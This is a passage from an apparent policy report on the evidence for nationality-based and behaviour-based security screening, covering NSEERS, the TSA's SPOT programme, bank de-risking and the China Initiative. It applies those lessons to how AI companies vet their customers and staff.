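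### What its defenders argued

Defenders of NSEERS said it prevented attacks by making it harder for terrorists to operate in the country, an effect that would not appear in any count of arrests. DHS argued that deporting thousands of people who had overstayed showed "sleeper" terrorists that the government would enforce immigration law. It also argued that a terrorist would have to obey the terms of a visa or risk removal.

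There is some evidence that immigration enforcement can hinder terrorist plots. The September 11 hijackers planned their travel around immigration rules, and DHS says three of them had overstayed their visas. Staff of the 9/11 Commission thought enforcement might have disrupted the plot if, for example, inspectors had refused entry to Mohamed Atta, a hijacker who arrived in January 2001 with the wrong visa. A senior al-Qaeda detainee also said that reviewing Muslims' immigration files and deporting people had made operations more difficult.

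The detainee's examples, though, were that tourist visas were hard to get without an interview and that consulates refused applicants whose papers were complete. Those obstacles came more from stricter visa rules than from the call-in. Atta carried the wrong visa, and an inspector could have acted on that whatever country had issued his passport.

Courts upheld the scheme without deciding whether it worked. In *Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008), four men whom the government had ordered deported after they registered argued, among other things, that NSEERS had caught few terrorists. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, replied that it had "no way of knowing" whether closer monitoring had deterred attacks. It also called the question irrelevant, because the legal test was only whether officials could rationally have expected the scheme to help. The judges thought this expectation was rational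 because the hijackers had come from predominantly Muslim countries and men of military age were a greater risk than women or children.

The scheme also had security drawbacks. Foreign governments objected to it. FBI director Robert Mueller told the commission that it had a downside, and another witness said that the call-in may have made immigrant communities less willing to pass information to the government. Kris Kobach, whom HuffPost's *Potential Trump Attorney General Created A Muslim Registry During The Bush Administration* credits with creating the scheme, called it worthwhile in January 2003. Nobody appears to have measured how many tips the government lost or how many plots the scheme prevented, so neither side can show which effect was larger.

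### Convictions as evidence for the test

Supporters of nationality screening can also point to court records. The Department of Justice's *DOJ, DHS Report* (2018) counted 549 people convicted in international terrorism cases between September 2001 and the end of 2016. Of these, 254 were not US citizens, 148 had been naturalised and 147 were citizens by birth.

A rule admitting every citizen would have let in 295 of the 549 people convicted, or 54%. Non-citizens made up the other 46%, compared with about 7% of people living in the United States, which gives a likelihood ratio of between 6 and 7.

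That ratio is probably too high. The Department of Justice included investigations of attacks planned or committed outside the United States, so some of the 254 may never have lived there and should not be compared with its residents. The list also leaves out domestic terrorism, and The Intercept's *The Government's Own Data Shows Country of Origin Is a Poor Predictor* (2017), criticising an earlier version of the data, noted that most domestic terrorists are born in the United States. It added that the FBI had concentrated its informants in Muslim communities, and that many of the convictions were for immigration violations or lying to agents. A study that included domestic terrorism and counted only serious offences could well find a much smaller difference.

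### Why the government ended it

DHS dropped the automatic follow-up interviews in December 2003 and stopped registering people in 2011, saying that newer systems collected the same information automatically. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) recommended abolishing the scheme. It found that border officers thought the registrations were of little use and that the database often failed to work properly.

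DHS kept the legal framework anyway. In a response quoted by the Cato Institute, it argued that writing new rules might take too long if it suddenly needed to register a category of foreigners. It abolished the framework only in December 2016, after an adviser to President-elect Trump had spoken of reviving the scheme, according to PBS's *Obama scraps post-9/11 registry that targeted Muslim immigrant men* (2016).

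The Department of Homeland Security's *Removal of Regulations Relating to Special Registration Process for Certain Nonimmigrants* (2016) calls the focus on designated nationalities "outmoded". In 2002 most temporary visitors entered without giving fingerprints, but by 2016 border officers fingerprinted and photographed nearly all of them, whatever their nationality, and the government checked passenger lists and visas against law enforcement records. The government had improved the check that everyone undergoes, as both airport-profiling papers discussed earlier had recommended.

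This does not show that nationality carries no information, and DHS still used it in narrower ways. Chinese citizens with long-term visitor visas had to update their details online before travelling, and a 2015 law barred people who also held Iranian, Iraqi, Sudanese or Syrian nationality from entering without a visa. In both cases nationality led to another check rather than a ban. The government returned to registration in 2025, but for nearly all foreigners. *Trump's Cruel Immigration Policies Have No Rational Justification Except to Harass* (Mehta and Box, 2025) describes a requirement that non-citizens aged 14 or over register if they had not done so when applying for a visa.

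### Watching passengers for fear

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, tried a different attribute in a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT). It began testing SPOT in 2003 and introduced it nationally in 2007. By 2012 the programme had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million.

Two officers watched the queue and talked briefly to passengers, spending less than 30 seconds on the average passenger. They gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Anyone whose points passed a threshold had a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the officers then saw more signs, or found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

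DHS paid a contractor to test the method. Over 11 months, officers at 43 airports searched and questioned 71,589 passengers chosen at random and 23,265 chosen by SPOT. The study, published in 2011, counted passengers as high-risk if they had fraudulent documents or seriously illegal items, or if the police arrested them. Passengers chosen by SPOT were between 4 and 52 times as likely to be high-risk as those chosen at random, depending on which of these outcomes the study used.

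When offenders are rare, that multiple is approximately the likelihood ratio, so if the true figure were 52, SPOT would be more informative than any birthplace test in the spy data. The study could estimate the multiple only because it had the random group, and records of spies and banned accounts include no such group.

But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) explains that the study did not treat the two groups alike. Passengers chosen by SPOT started the search with enough points to have been flagged, while random passengers usually started with few or none. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so SPOT passengers reached it more easily and had more chances to be arrested. All the random passengers who were arrested had false documents or illegal items, whereas most arrests of SPOT passengers were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, drunkenness or disorderly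 conduct.

GAO found other faults:

- **Officers knew who was who.** They may have searched random passengers less carefully because they expected to find nothing.
- **The timing differed.** 61% of the random searches took place between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches, and the mix of travellers changes with the seasons.
- **The airports were not representative.** The contractor had proposed a sample of 143, but TSA used 43 whose managers decided to take part.
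- **Some of the random selection wasn't random.** At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked that passenger. Officials at several others excluded types of passenger whom they thought it unreasonable to search.

Only some of these faults favour SPOT. Less careful searches of random passengers would make it look better than it was. Excluding some types of passenger would make it look worse, because GAO considered those people potentially lower-risk, and leaving them out would raise the share of random passengers found to be high-risk. The seasonal difference could work either way, and the choice of airports means the result may not hold at other airports that used SPOT. DHS rejected the criticism and accused GAO of using misleading statistics. GAO replied that it had repeated the contractor's calculations on the same data. This dispute doesn't affect the problem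 of unequal treatment, which arises from how officers ran the searches.

Even a perfect comparison would mostly have tested whether officers could spot smugglers and people with forged papers, who are much more common than terrorists. Nobody knows whether terrorists behave the same way in a queue. At 49 airports in 2011 and 2012, officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or about one in every 167 passengers referred. The recorded grounds for arrest were fraudulent documents, illegal presence in the country, warrants, drugs, undeclared currency and "other". The TSA said it rarely learned what became of the cases it sent to other agencies, so it could not tell whether any involved terrorism.

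### How well people spot a liar

GAO also reviewed research on lie detection covering more than 400 studies. People judging by behavior could tell liars from truthful people 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If they were equally accurate with both groups, they would flag 54% of liars and 46% of truthful people, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. One review found that people with training in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others. Fidgeting and avoiding eye contact were weakly related to lying, and in experiments liars moved their hands and feet less than truthful people.

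Airport officers also have to judge people's intentions rather than their statements, and there is less evidence that this can be done. According to an earlier GAO review, the National Academy of Sciences reported in 2008 that there was no scientific support for inferring something as complex as terrorist intent from a person's behaviour or physiology.

SPOT officers did not apply the method consistently either. Some made 26 referrals in 160 hours and others made none. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than anything else. Differences between airports' passengers could account for this, as TSA suggested, but 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said that colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

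Officers who think they are judging behaviour may instead be judging appearance. GAO describes a small study of a similar programme in another country, where security staff questioned a larger share of the passengers officers had picked for their behaviour than of those picked at random. But the two groups looked different, and the gap in questioning disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people of similar appearance. The researchers attributed the original result more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

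SPOT's failure is therefore not evidence against every behavioural signal. Two officers may disagree about whether a traveller looks nervous, and many harmless travellers are nervous, whereas a forged passport is evidence of an act and another officer can inspect it. Even random searches found some forged papers in the validation study. The research GAO reviewed was also more encouraging about interviews with unexpected questions, which a false story may not cover. A company could use that method with an applicant who claims to be testing a hospital's network, though the research concerned lies told in person.

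### How banks check customers

Banks use both identity and behaviour. In the United States, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, then verify who they are. If the customer is a company, the bank must usually identify the people who own or control it. The bank must also understand what the account is for. It uses all this to build a risk profile, which can include the customer's line of business, how much cash they handle and the countries they send money to.

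A café might tell its bank to expect about $8,000 in cash each week. Monitoring software compares the café's payments with that profile and raises an alert if, for example, $60,000 arrives from a foreign company and leaves for a third country the next day. An analyst may close the alert after finding that the owner has sold a property abroad. If the analyst can't explain the payment, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The bank normally has 30 days to file and must not tell the customer.

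A bank should therefore ask more questions and monitor more closely when a customer has a connection with a risky country, but the evidence for a report comes mainly from the payments. The bank can file a report without closing the account.

American financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN's review of that year. The clearest official figure on how many are investigated comes from Europol, the European Union's police agency. *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) reported that European authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports they received, a share that had not changed since 2006.

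An American survey found lower figures. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), published by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, covers the work of 19 institutions in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that led to a follow-up from law enforcement was 4%. That figure may understate how useful the reports were, because police can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it, and the institute wanted lighter rules.

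These percentages show how much work the system creates for each case that somebody pursues. They are not false positive rates, because understaffed investigators may ignore a report about a real money launderer, and the banks don't know how many launderers never triggered an alert.

Official figures look far more impressive when they start from criminal cases and count how many suspects appeared in financial firms' filings. The US tax service's criminal investigators reported in 2024 that the main suspect appeared in such filings in about 87% of the cases they had recently recommended for prosecution. Those filings include routine reports of cash transactions over $10,000, so many harmless shopkeepers appear in them too. The 87% is close to a measure of sensitivity, the share of offenders a system flags. It can be true even if only a few per cent of suspicious-activity reports lead to any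 result, so anyone judging an AI company's monitoring would need both kinds of figure.

Banks can tolerate many false alarms because most do little harm. The café owner never learns about an alert that an analyst closes in ten minutes. False alarms do much more harm when the bank acts on the customer's risk rating alone.

### When banks drop a whole group

Some banks have responded to the rules by avoiding customers they consider risky instead of examining them. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering, calls this de-risking. A bank may close the accounts of every money-transfer firm that serves a particular country, or stop handling payments for banks there.

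In 2013, Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a firm that many Somalis abroad used to send money to relatives. Dahabshiil obtained a temporary court order to keep the account open. Somalia had hardly any working banks, so families had few other ways to receive money. Barclays was concerned that money-transfer firms might have weak controls against crime, but closing the account would have affected all of Dahabshiil's customers, whatever they had done.

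Regulators have repeatedly said that their rules don't require banks to cut off whole classes of customers. In October 2014 the Financial Action Task Force said that banks should judge customers case by case instead. US banking regulators said in 2022 that customers of a particular type do not all present the same risk. The European Banking Authority has warned that refusing entire categories of customers can be a sign of poor risk management.

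These statements have had limited effect because de-risking often makes commercial sense. If a customer earns a bank $100 a year but a high risk rating obliges the bank to spend $300 a year checking the account, the bank loses money even if it is certain the customer is harmless. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) identified profitability as the main factor in these decisions. It also warned that de-risking pushes payments out of the regulated system and out of investigators' view.

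A bank that stops serving a country will record fewer suspicious payments from it. That would look like a safety improvement even if the same money were moving through a less careful firm.

### What carries over to AI accounts

An AI company resembles a bank more than a border post because it has a continuing record of what each customer does. The most useful entries in that record are acts. A request for help stealing passwords from a hospital's network is evidence more like a forged passport than a nervous face. But a company could repeat SPOT's weakness by scoring users for vague qualities such as an evasive tone. People writing in a second language might well score badly, in which case the company would unintentionally be testing language ability.

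AI companies are also much better placed than TSA to run a fair comparison. They could mix flagged accounts with a random sample and have reviewers check them without knowing which is which. The records would still be available for a second review, unlike a passenger who has boarded a plane. The sample would have to be large, because at the earlier example's rate of one misuser in 10,000, even 71,589 random accounts, as many as the airports' random searches, would contain only about seven misusers.

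AI companies lack the powers behind the government schemes. Under NSEERS, officials could order people to appear and arrest those who had broken the law, whereas an AI company can only close an account. Banks can't arrest anyone either, but a launderer needs banks repeatedly, and all American banks report to the same agency. Someone misusing an AI model may need only a few answers and can ask a different company for the rest. AI companies exchange tips, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the political posts in Kenya, but they don't report every suspicion to a common agency.

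An AI company has to decide whether to allow a request before its model answers, because it can't take back instructions for an attack. A bank can take 30 days to file a report because investigators can often trace the money later. Harmless users therefore notice an AI company's false alarms, while a bank's customers would never hear about a mistaken report. The company can make false alarms less disruptive by sending doubtful requests to a weaker model or asking for more information, as a bank does when it queries a payment.

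AI companies that adopt KYC checks would, like banks, have an incentive to de-risk. Customers in some countries will cost more to verify, because fewer of their documents are easy to check, and will often pay less. A company could drop those countries to save money and describe the decision as a security measure. A regulator could test that claim by asking how much misuse the company had found in each country it dropped, and how many of its customers there had done nothing wrong.

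## Whom nationality tests wrongly exclude or accuse

A company that cuts off every customer in a country cannot find out which of them were harmless. Prosecutors leave a better record of their mistakes, because they have to prove their charges in court or withdraw them. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran a programme against theft and spying on China's behalf. Its failed cases show who comes under suspicion when officials start from a person's foreign ties.

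### The China Initiative

The Department of Justice announced the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue hacking, trade-secret theft and economic espionage (stealing business secrets for a foreign government). It justified the programme partly by its own caseload. About 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of its trade-secret cases had some link to China (Department of Justice, 2020).

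The Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to its China Initiative, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database in 2021. Only 19 of its 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. In *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026), Yang, who leads a civil rights group for Asian Americans, cites these figures and says the vast majority of the cases concerned research paperwork. That is an overstatement, because the other 58 cases also included hacking and export control violations. The reporters counted convictions for only about a quarter of the defendants, but many of the rest were in China, where American courts could not try them, so the low figure does not mean that most were innocent.

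In the paperwork cases, scientists were accused of not telling a university or funding agency about a post, grant or contract in China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were under open investigation and about two dozen had been charged.

Agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 over Chinese affiliations missing from a grant application, and his research group dispersed. A year later prosecutors dropped the case because the government could "no longer meet its burden of proof at trial", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). The next day prosecutors agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, a former University of Arkansas professor, who pleaded guilty to one false statement to the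 FBI.

### The trial of Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, was a Chinese-born Canadian citizen. The FBI asked him to spy for the US government, and he refused. The FBI then kept him under surveillance for two years, as it admitted at his trial, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

Agents arrested Hu in February 2020. Prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. According to CSET's *Professor acquittal*, he was the 12th professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the initiative, and the first to go to trial.

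US law bars NASA from paying for joint work with Chinese institutions, and Hu had a link with Beijing University of Technology while NASA was funding one of his projects. Prosecutors said he had hidden the link, and showed that it was missing from the CV he gave the University of Tennessee in 2013, his 2018 tenure application, and the university's forms on outside interests. They did not charge him with stealing or passing on anything.

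The jury could not agree after three days, and the judge, Thomas Varlan, declared a mistrial in June 2021. Prosecutors planned to retry Hu, but in September Varlan acquitted him on every count, according to Voice of America (VOA). University officials had testified that they would have expected Hu to disclose the post. But the form on outside interests gave "receiving payments for services exceeding $10,000" as an example of what to report, so a reasonable person might have thought smaller sums didn't count. Varlan did not accept that the omissions showed a scheme to defraud NASA, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

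The university had cut ties with Hu soon after the charges, and later offered him his job back.

The FBI was right that Hu had a tie to a Chinese university but wrong about what the tie meant. A nationality test that flagged only Chinese citizens would have passed him because he was Canadian, while a test based on birthplace would have flagged him. Neither result would have helped show whether he had deceived NASA. Deciding that took a trial and a close reading of the forms.

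### Outcomes by surname

One case can't show whether prosecutors make such mistakes more often with one group than another. Kim's (2021) *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* examined 276 people charged under that Act between 1996 and 2020. The Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans that campaigns against racial profiling, co-sponsored the study.

Court files rarely record ethnicity, so Kim's team classified defendants by name. It counted a defendant as possibly innocent if a jury acquitted them, prosecutors dropped every charge, or their only conviction was for a "process" offence such as lying to investigators.

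| | Western names | Chinese names | All Asian names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly innocent | 11% | 25% | 26% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 62% | 22% | 31% |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Average sentence if convicted | 12 months | 27 months | 23 months |
| Justice Department issued a press release | 51% | 83% | 80% |

There were only 137 defendants with Western names and 129 with Asian names, so the first row is based on at most about 15 and 34 people, respectively. Kim also warns that a prosecutor may drop a case for reasons other than innocence, such as a judge excluding key evidence. He could not check whether the Asian defendants stole more valuable secrets, which could explain the difference in sentences.

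Among defendants of Asian descent whom Kim's team treated as US citizens, one in three was possibly innocent, compared with 26% of all Asian defendants. The share among foreign nationals must therefore have been below 26%. US citizenship did not protect these defendants from false accusations. The comparison is rough because the team assumed that anyone the government had not called a foreigner was a citizen.

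Economists' standard test for bias in such figures comes from Gary Becker. If prosecutors require equally strong evidence against everyone, the weakest cases they bring should succeed equally often in every group. A group whose weakest cases fail more often has probably faced charges on thinner evidence. Average success rates can mislead because they can differ between groups even when prosecutors apply the same standard. For example, if prosecutors charge anyone with at least a 70% chance of conviction, one group's cases might all have a 75% chance and another's a 95% chance. *Red Scare?* therefore tests the arguably marginal cases separately, using prosecutions from 1996 to mid-2021. Defendants with Chinese names faced harsher indictments, but their cases collapsed more often and juries and judges found them guilty on fewer counts, both across all cases and among the marginal ones.

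Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* also found that the share prices of listed companies that had supposedly lost secrets reacted much less when the defendants were of Chinese descent. If those defendants had stolen more valuable secrets, investors should have reacted more strongly to news of the thefts.

Wrongful charges explain only part of the high Asian share. Applying the first row of the table to everyone would leave about 122 defendants with Western names and 95 with Asian names, which lowers the number of Asian defendants per Western one by about a sixth, from 0.94 to 0.78. Asian Americans were 7% of the population in 2020, so they would still be heavily over-represented. The remaining gap probably reflects a mix of who works in the industries that hold trade secrets, real theft for Chinese companies, and where investigators looked.

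Kim's data contain one real test of nationality as a predictor. Courts released 249 of the defendants on bail, including 26 Chinese citizens. Only one person fled, a Chinese citizen. Holding all 26 would have prevented the escape, but it would also have jailed 25 people who didn't flee. Judges had presumably already denied bail to the defendants who seemed most likely to flee, so the figures can't show how many would have fled if everyone had been released.

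### How attention turns into evidence

According to Yang, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division told prosecutors in all 94 federal districts in 2020 to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft, although there was no apparent reason to think such crimes were happening in every district. Cases brought to meet that demand increase the share of prosecutions that involve China.

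Invented numbers can illustrate the loop that Press described with police who breathalyse people named Patrick. Suppose that 10,000 researchers have ties to China and 90,000 do not, and that one in 1,000 in each group steals secrets. There are then 10 thieves in the first group and 90 in the second. Investigators examine 1,000 people from each group and recognise every thief they examine, so on average they catch one from each. Researchers with ties to China make up half of the thieves caught but only a tenth of all researchers, so the likelihood ratio for such ties appears to be 5 when it is actually 1.

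If officials divide next year's examinations in proportion to this year's arrests, they will again examine 1,000 researchers from each group and get the same result. More years of such data won't correct the error, but examining researchers at random would, because then about nine in ten of the thieves caught would have no ties to China.

People outside government also read prosecution figures as a measure of the threat. *More Than 90 Percent of US Economic Espionage Prosecutions Involve China* (2020), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites that share as evidence that China is by far the largest source of economic espionage. But the offence by definition requires a foreign beneficiary, so the count leaves out thefts for American companies. Among all of Kim's defendants, 46% allegedly stole for someone in China and 42% for someone in the United States. According to the Cato Institute's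 account of Nowrasteh's spy data, two-thirds of the Chinese-born offenders took commercial secrets, such as a coating for the inside of drinks cans, that rarely involved national security.

Court records also leave out people the FBI investigated but never charged. The USC U.S.-China Institute quotes FBI director Christopher Wray as saying the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case nearly every 10 hours. That would be almost 900 a year. The FBI opens many such cases to watch a foreign service rather than to prosecute anyone, so the number doesn't measure false suspicion, but it is far larger than the number of people who could clear their names in court.

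### The Justice Department's defence

Matthew Olsen, who took over the National Security Division in late 2021, reviewed the programme and ended it in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) argued that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work. He described recent prosecutions for spying, thefts of semiconductor technology, and Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign in which Chinese officials tried to force people living in the United States to return to China. In one case they brought a man's elderly father from China to warn the son that his family would be harmed if he stayed.

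Fox Hunt is good evidence that China's government will threaten people's relatives, and that danger is the best argument for a nationality test. The threats were meant to make people return to China rather than to obtain secrets, but the same method could work on an engineer.

When an investigation starts from a missing file or a payment, a defender of the initiative could fairly say that it was aimed at a government, and that a prosecutor who focuses on theft for China isn't applying a test to Chinese people. That distinction no longer holds when the investigation starts from a person's ties to China, as Hu's seems to have done.

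Olsen conceded only that grouping the cases together had created a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for people with ties to China. The outcome tests suggest that the problem went beyond perception. Olsen put academic cases under closer national supervision. Prosecutors would have to consider whether the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and how it was connected to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected past omissions would have less reason to fear charges. These changes improve the second check but leave open how investigators choose whom to examine.

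The China Initiative's practices may be returning without its name. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the defence lawyer Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, described a large rise in investigations of researchers linked to China, most of which had not led to charges. Fisher sees only people who hire a lawyer, so his account is a warning sign but can't measure the rise. The House Appropriations Committee had voted to order the programme's revival, but lawmakers removed that wording from the 2026 spending bill after protests, according to NextShark's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

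### Scientists who faced no charge

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
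| Want to avoid federal grants (among those who have held one) | 45% |
| Fear doing research | 42% |
| Want to contribute to US leadership in science | 89% |

Of those who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

Xie and colleagues did not sample at random, because no national list of such scientists exists. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer a survey from a campaigning group, and the researchers say that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Two similar surveys gave consistent results, but they may share the same biases. The study also had no comparison group of, say, Indian or German scientists, and no survey from before 2018 to compare with. Some of the fear may have had causes other than the initiative, since 83% of respondents had suffered insults outside work in the past year.

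According to the South China Morning Post's *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*, 54.4% of the respondents were naturalised citizens and another 36.8% were permanent residents. About nine in ten were therefore not "foreign persons" under the rule that the June 2026 order used. Even if officials think a rule affects only foreigners, citizens and permanent residents of the same origin may understand it differently.

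Most Chinese-born scientists stayed, but departures rose. Xie and colleagues tracked moves through the addresses that scientists gave on 2.3 million papers. The yearly number of less-published scientists returning to China was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level by 2018, and five to six times that level by 2021, except in the life sciences. A summary of the final version by Stanford SCCEI reports that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, with two-thirds going to China. China was also offering more money and prestige over these years, so only part of the rise can be due to fear.

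Better evidence of lost work comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigations into grant holders' undisclosed foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* compares scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group published less in the life sciences and its papers had less influence. Most scientists in that group were never investigated. The paper also reports interviews with 12 scientists, two of whom had lost NIH funding for several years.

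### Diplomats and borrowers

The US State Department used to bar some of its diplomats from serving in a particular country or working on its affairs. It imposed these "assignment restrictions" during security clearance, usually because of relatives or other foreign ties. Andy Kim, later a US senator, worked for the department and learned that it had barred him from Korean matters, although he had not applied to work on them. His parents had emigrated from South Korea, an American ally.

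These diplomats had already passed the individual judgement that a security clearance requires. The State Department added a cruder test to this, which kept out the staff most likely to know the local language. Like clearance refusals, the restrictions left no evidence about whether they worked. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, ended them in 2023, but the department kept a separate review for people going to posts where foreign spying is most intense.

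Citizenship rules can also widen quickly. In December 2025 the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to American firms, said that foreigners could own up to 5% of a borrowing company, unless they were Chinese citizens. From March 2026 it required every direct or indirect owner of a borrower in its two main loan programmes to be a US citizen or national living in the country. A family restaurant could then lose its loan because a green card holder owned 1% of it. Yang accepts that the agency has a reason to keep foreign governments out of its programmes, but argues that it is treating ordinary family ownership as a threat.

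### What exclusion costs AI companies

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that in July 2023 about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a group that includes naturalised Americans and Americans who studied abroad. It also reports that 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China, and that 72% of AI researchers with a Chinese education work at American institutions.

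Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the company's two newest models for two weeks in June 2026. A lasting rule would matter far more to most researchers than a two-week gap, because someone who can't use an unreleased model can't test it, improve it or look for its faults. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

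People whom the United States drives out also take their knowledge with them. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved back to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. The initiative may have had little to do with his move, although Chinese social media users credited it. The older case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech, is clearer. He lost his career in the 1950s when officials accused him of communist sympathies, though they never charged him. He left for China in 1955 and led the development of its missiles, so if the accusation was false, officials created the danger they meant to prevent.

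Just Security proposes vetting employees according to what they can access. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and be screened against government lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few who could move a model's weights would need something close to a security clearance. The company would also log employees' prompts and the models' responses. Such a system would probably have caught Linwei Ding's copying at Google without barring all Chinese engineers.

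It would not help everyone, because some work may still need an export licence. Each licence covers one person, and the employee cannot do the work until the government decides. The State Department's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for arms technology.

### Discrimination law in hiring

Two federal laws limit when American employers can exclude foreigners. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by national origin, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) that refusing all non-citizens is not, by itself, national-origin discrimination. The Immigration and Nationality Act now separately protects citizens, many permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum from unequal treatment over their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

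A company may usually refuse to hire anyone on a temporary visa, but it risks a national-origin claim if it hires Canadians on such visas and refuses Chinese citizens. In the spy data, a test limited to a few countries looked much more informative than a ban on all foreigners, but the narrower test carries more legal risk for an employer that adopts it on its own initiative. Title VII makes an exception for jobs in which a statute or executive order imposes security requirements.

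US export rules count permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as "US persons", so a company may share controlled technology with them as freely as with citizens. General Motors nevertheless required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them, because it had combined its export check with its check on the right to work. In 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim over this. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export law forbade it. The government dropped the case in 2025 before any court had decided it.

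These companies were cautious and turned away people the law allowed them to hire, because a penalty for an illegal export can be ruinous, while a settlement over hiring is small. An AI company that has to apply a nationality rule at short notice will have the same incentive.

### Refusing a customer

Employment law doesn't cover the people who buy access to a model. The rules for customers depend on where they live.

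| Place | Refusing a customer for ethnic origin | Refusing a customer for citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | Unlawful in making contracts, under a law dating from 1866 | Appeals courts disagree about private businesses |
| California | Unlawful under the Unruh Civil Rights Act | Unlawful under the same Act, with an exception for what federal law requires |
| European Union | Unlawful under the Race Equality Directive of 2000 | Unlawful for most online services when the customer is an EU citizen or resident, with an exception for what EU or national law requires |

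California's law matters most because Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters there. It lists citizenship, immigration status and primary language among the protected characteristics, and a customer can claim at least $4,000 for each violation. A company that refused foreigners in California while the June 2026 order was in force could have cited the order as a defence, but a company that did so voluntarily could not.

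The European rule on citizenship comes from the Geo-blocking Regulation of 2018, which protects a Chinese student living in Berlin as well as a German. Because an American export order is not EU law, a company that obeyed one by refusing some European customers and serving others could breach the regulation. Withdrawing the model from everyone in the EU would probably be lawful, since it would treat all European customers alike. The regulation may therefore push a company towards excluding more people.

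Neither set of laws stops a company from refusing a customer because of what that customer did. Restricting access based on requests and account history carries much less legal risk, provided that these signals measure conduct.

### Names, languages and journeys

A signal can discriminate even if it doesn't include nationality. Kim's team sorted 272 of 276 defendants into ethnic groups by their names, with some help from internet searches. Software that sees customers' names could learn to sort them the same way from past decisions, even without a field for ethnicity. Writing in Simplified Chinese, paying through a Chinese bank and logging in from Shanghai would also act as proxies for nationality.

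Travel is harder to judge, because it can be a real warning sign. Under the State Department's arms rules, nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled technology, and a company may instead examine an employee's "substantive contacts". These include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business ties there. Monthly meetings with a foreign official are a reasonable concern, but a person who visits their parents every New Year also travels regularly, and immigrants are much more likely than other people to have parents abroad.

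Comparing people of similar background shows whether a signal such as travel to China adds anything. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff. Of the 100 who were born in China, 60 travel there regularly, while only 9 of the other 900 do. Ten employees turn out to be thieves, five from each group, and three of the thieves, all born in China, were regular travellers. Across the whole company, 30% of thieves travelled regularly and about 7% of harmless staff did, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. Among the Chinese-born staff, however, 60% of both the thieves and the harmless people did. Once the company knows where someone was born, it learns nothing more from their travel, so using travel as a signal would amount to using birthplace.

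Courts can also find that a neutrally worded rule discriminates. The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, but at normal height elsewhere. It said this was because people in the district tampered with meters. The rule did not mention ethnicity, but in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that it could still be ethnic discrimination. The complainant was a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma.

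## How AI access programmes choose their users now

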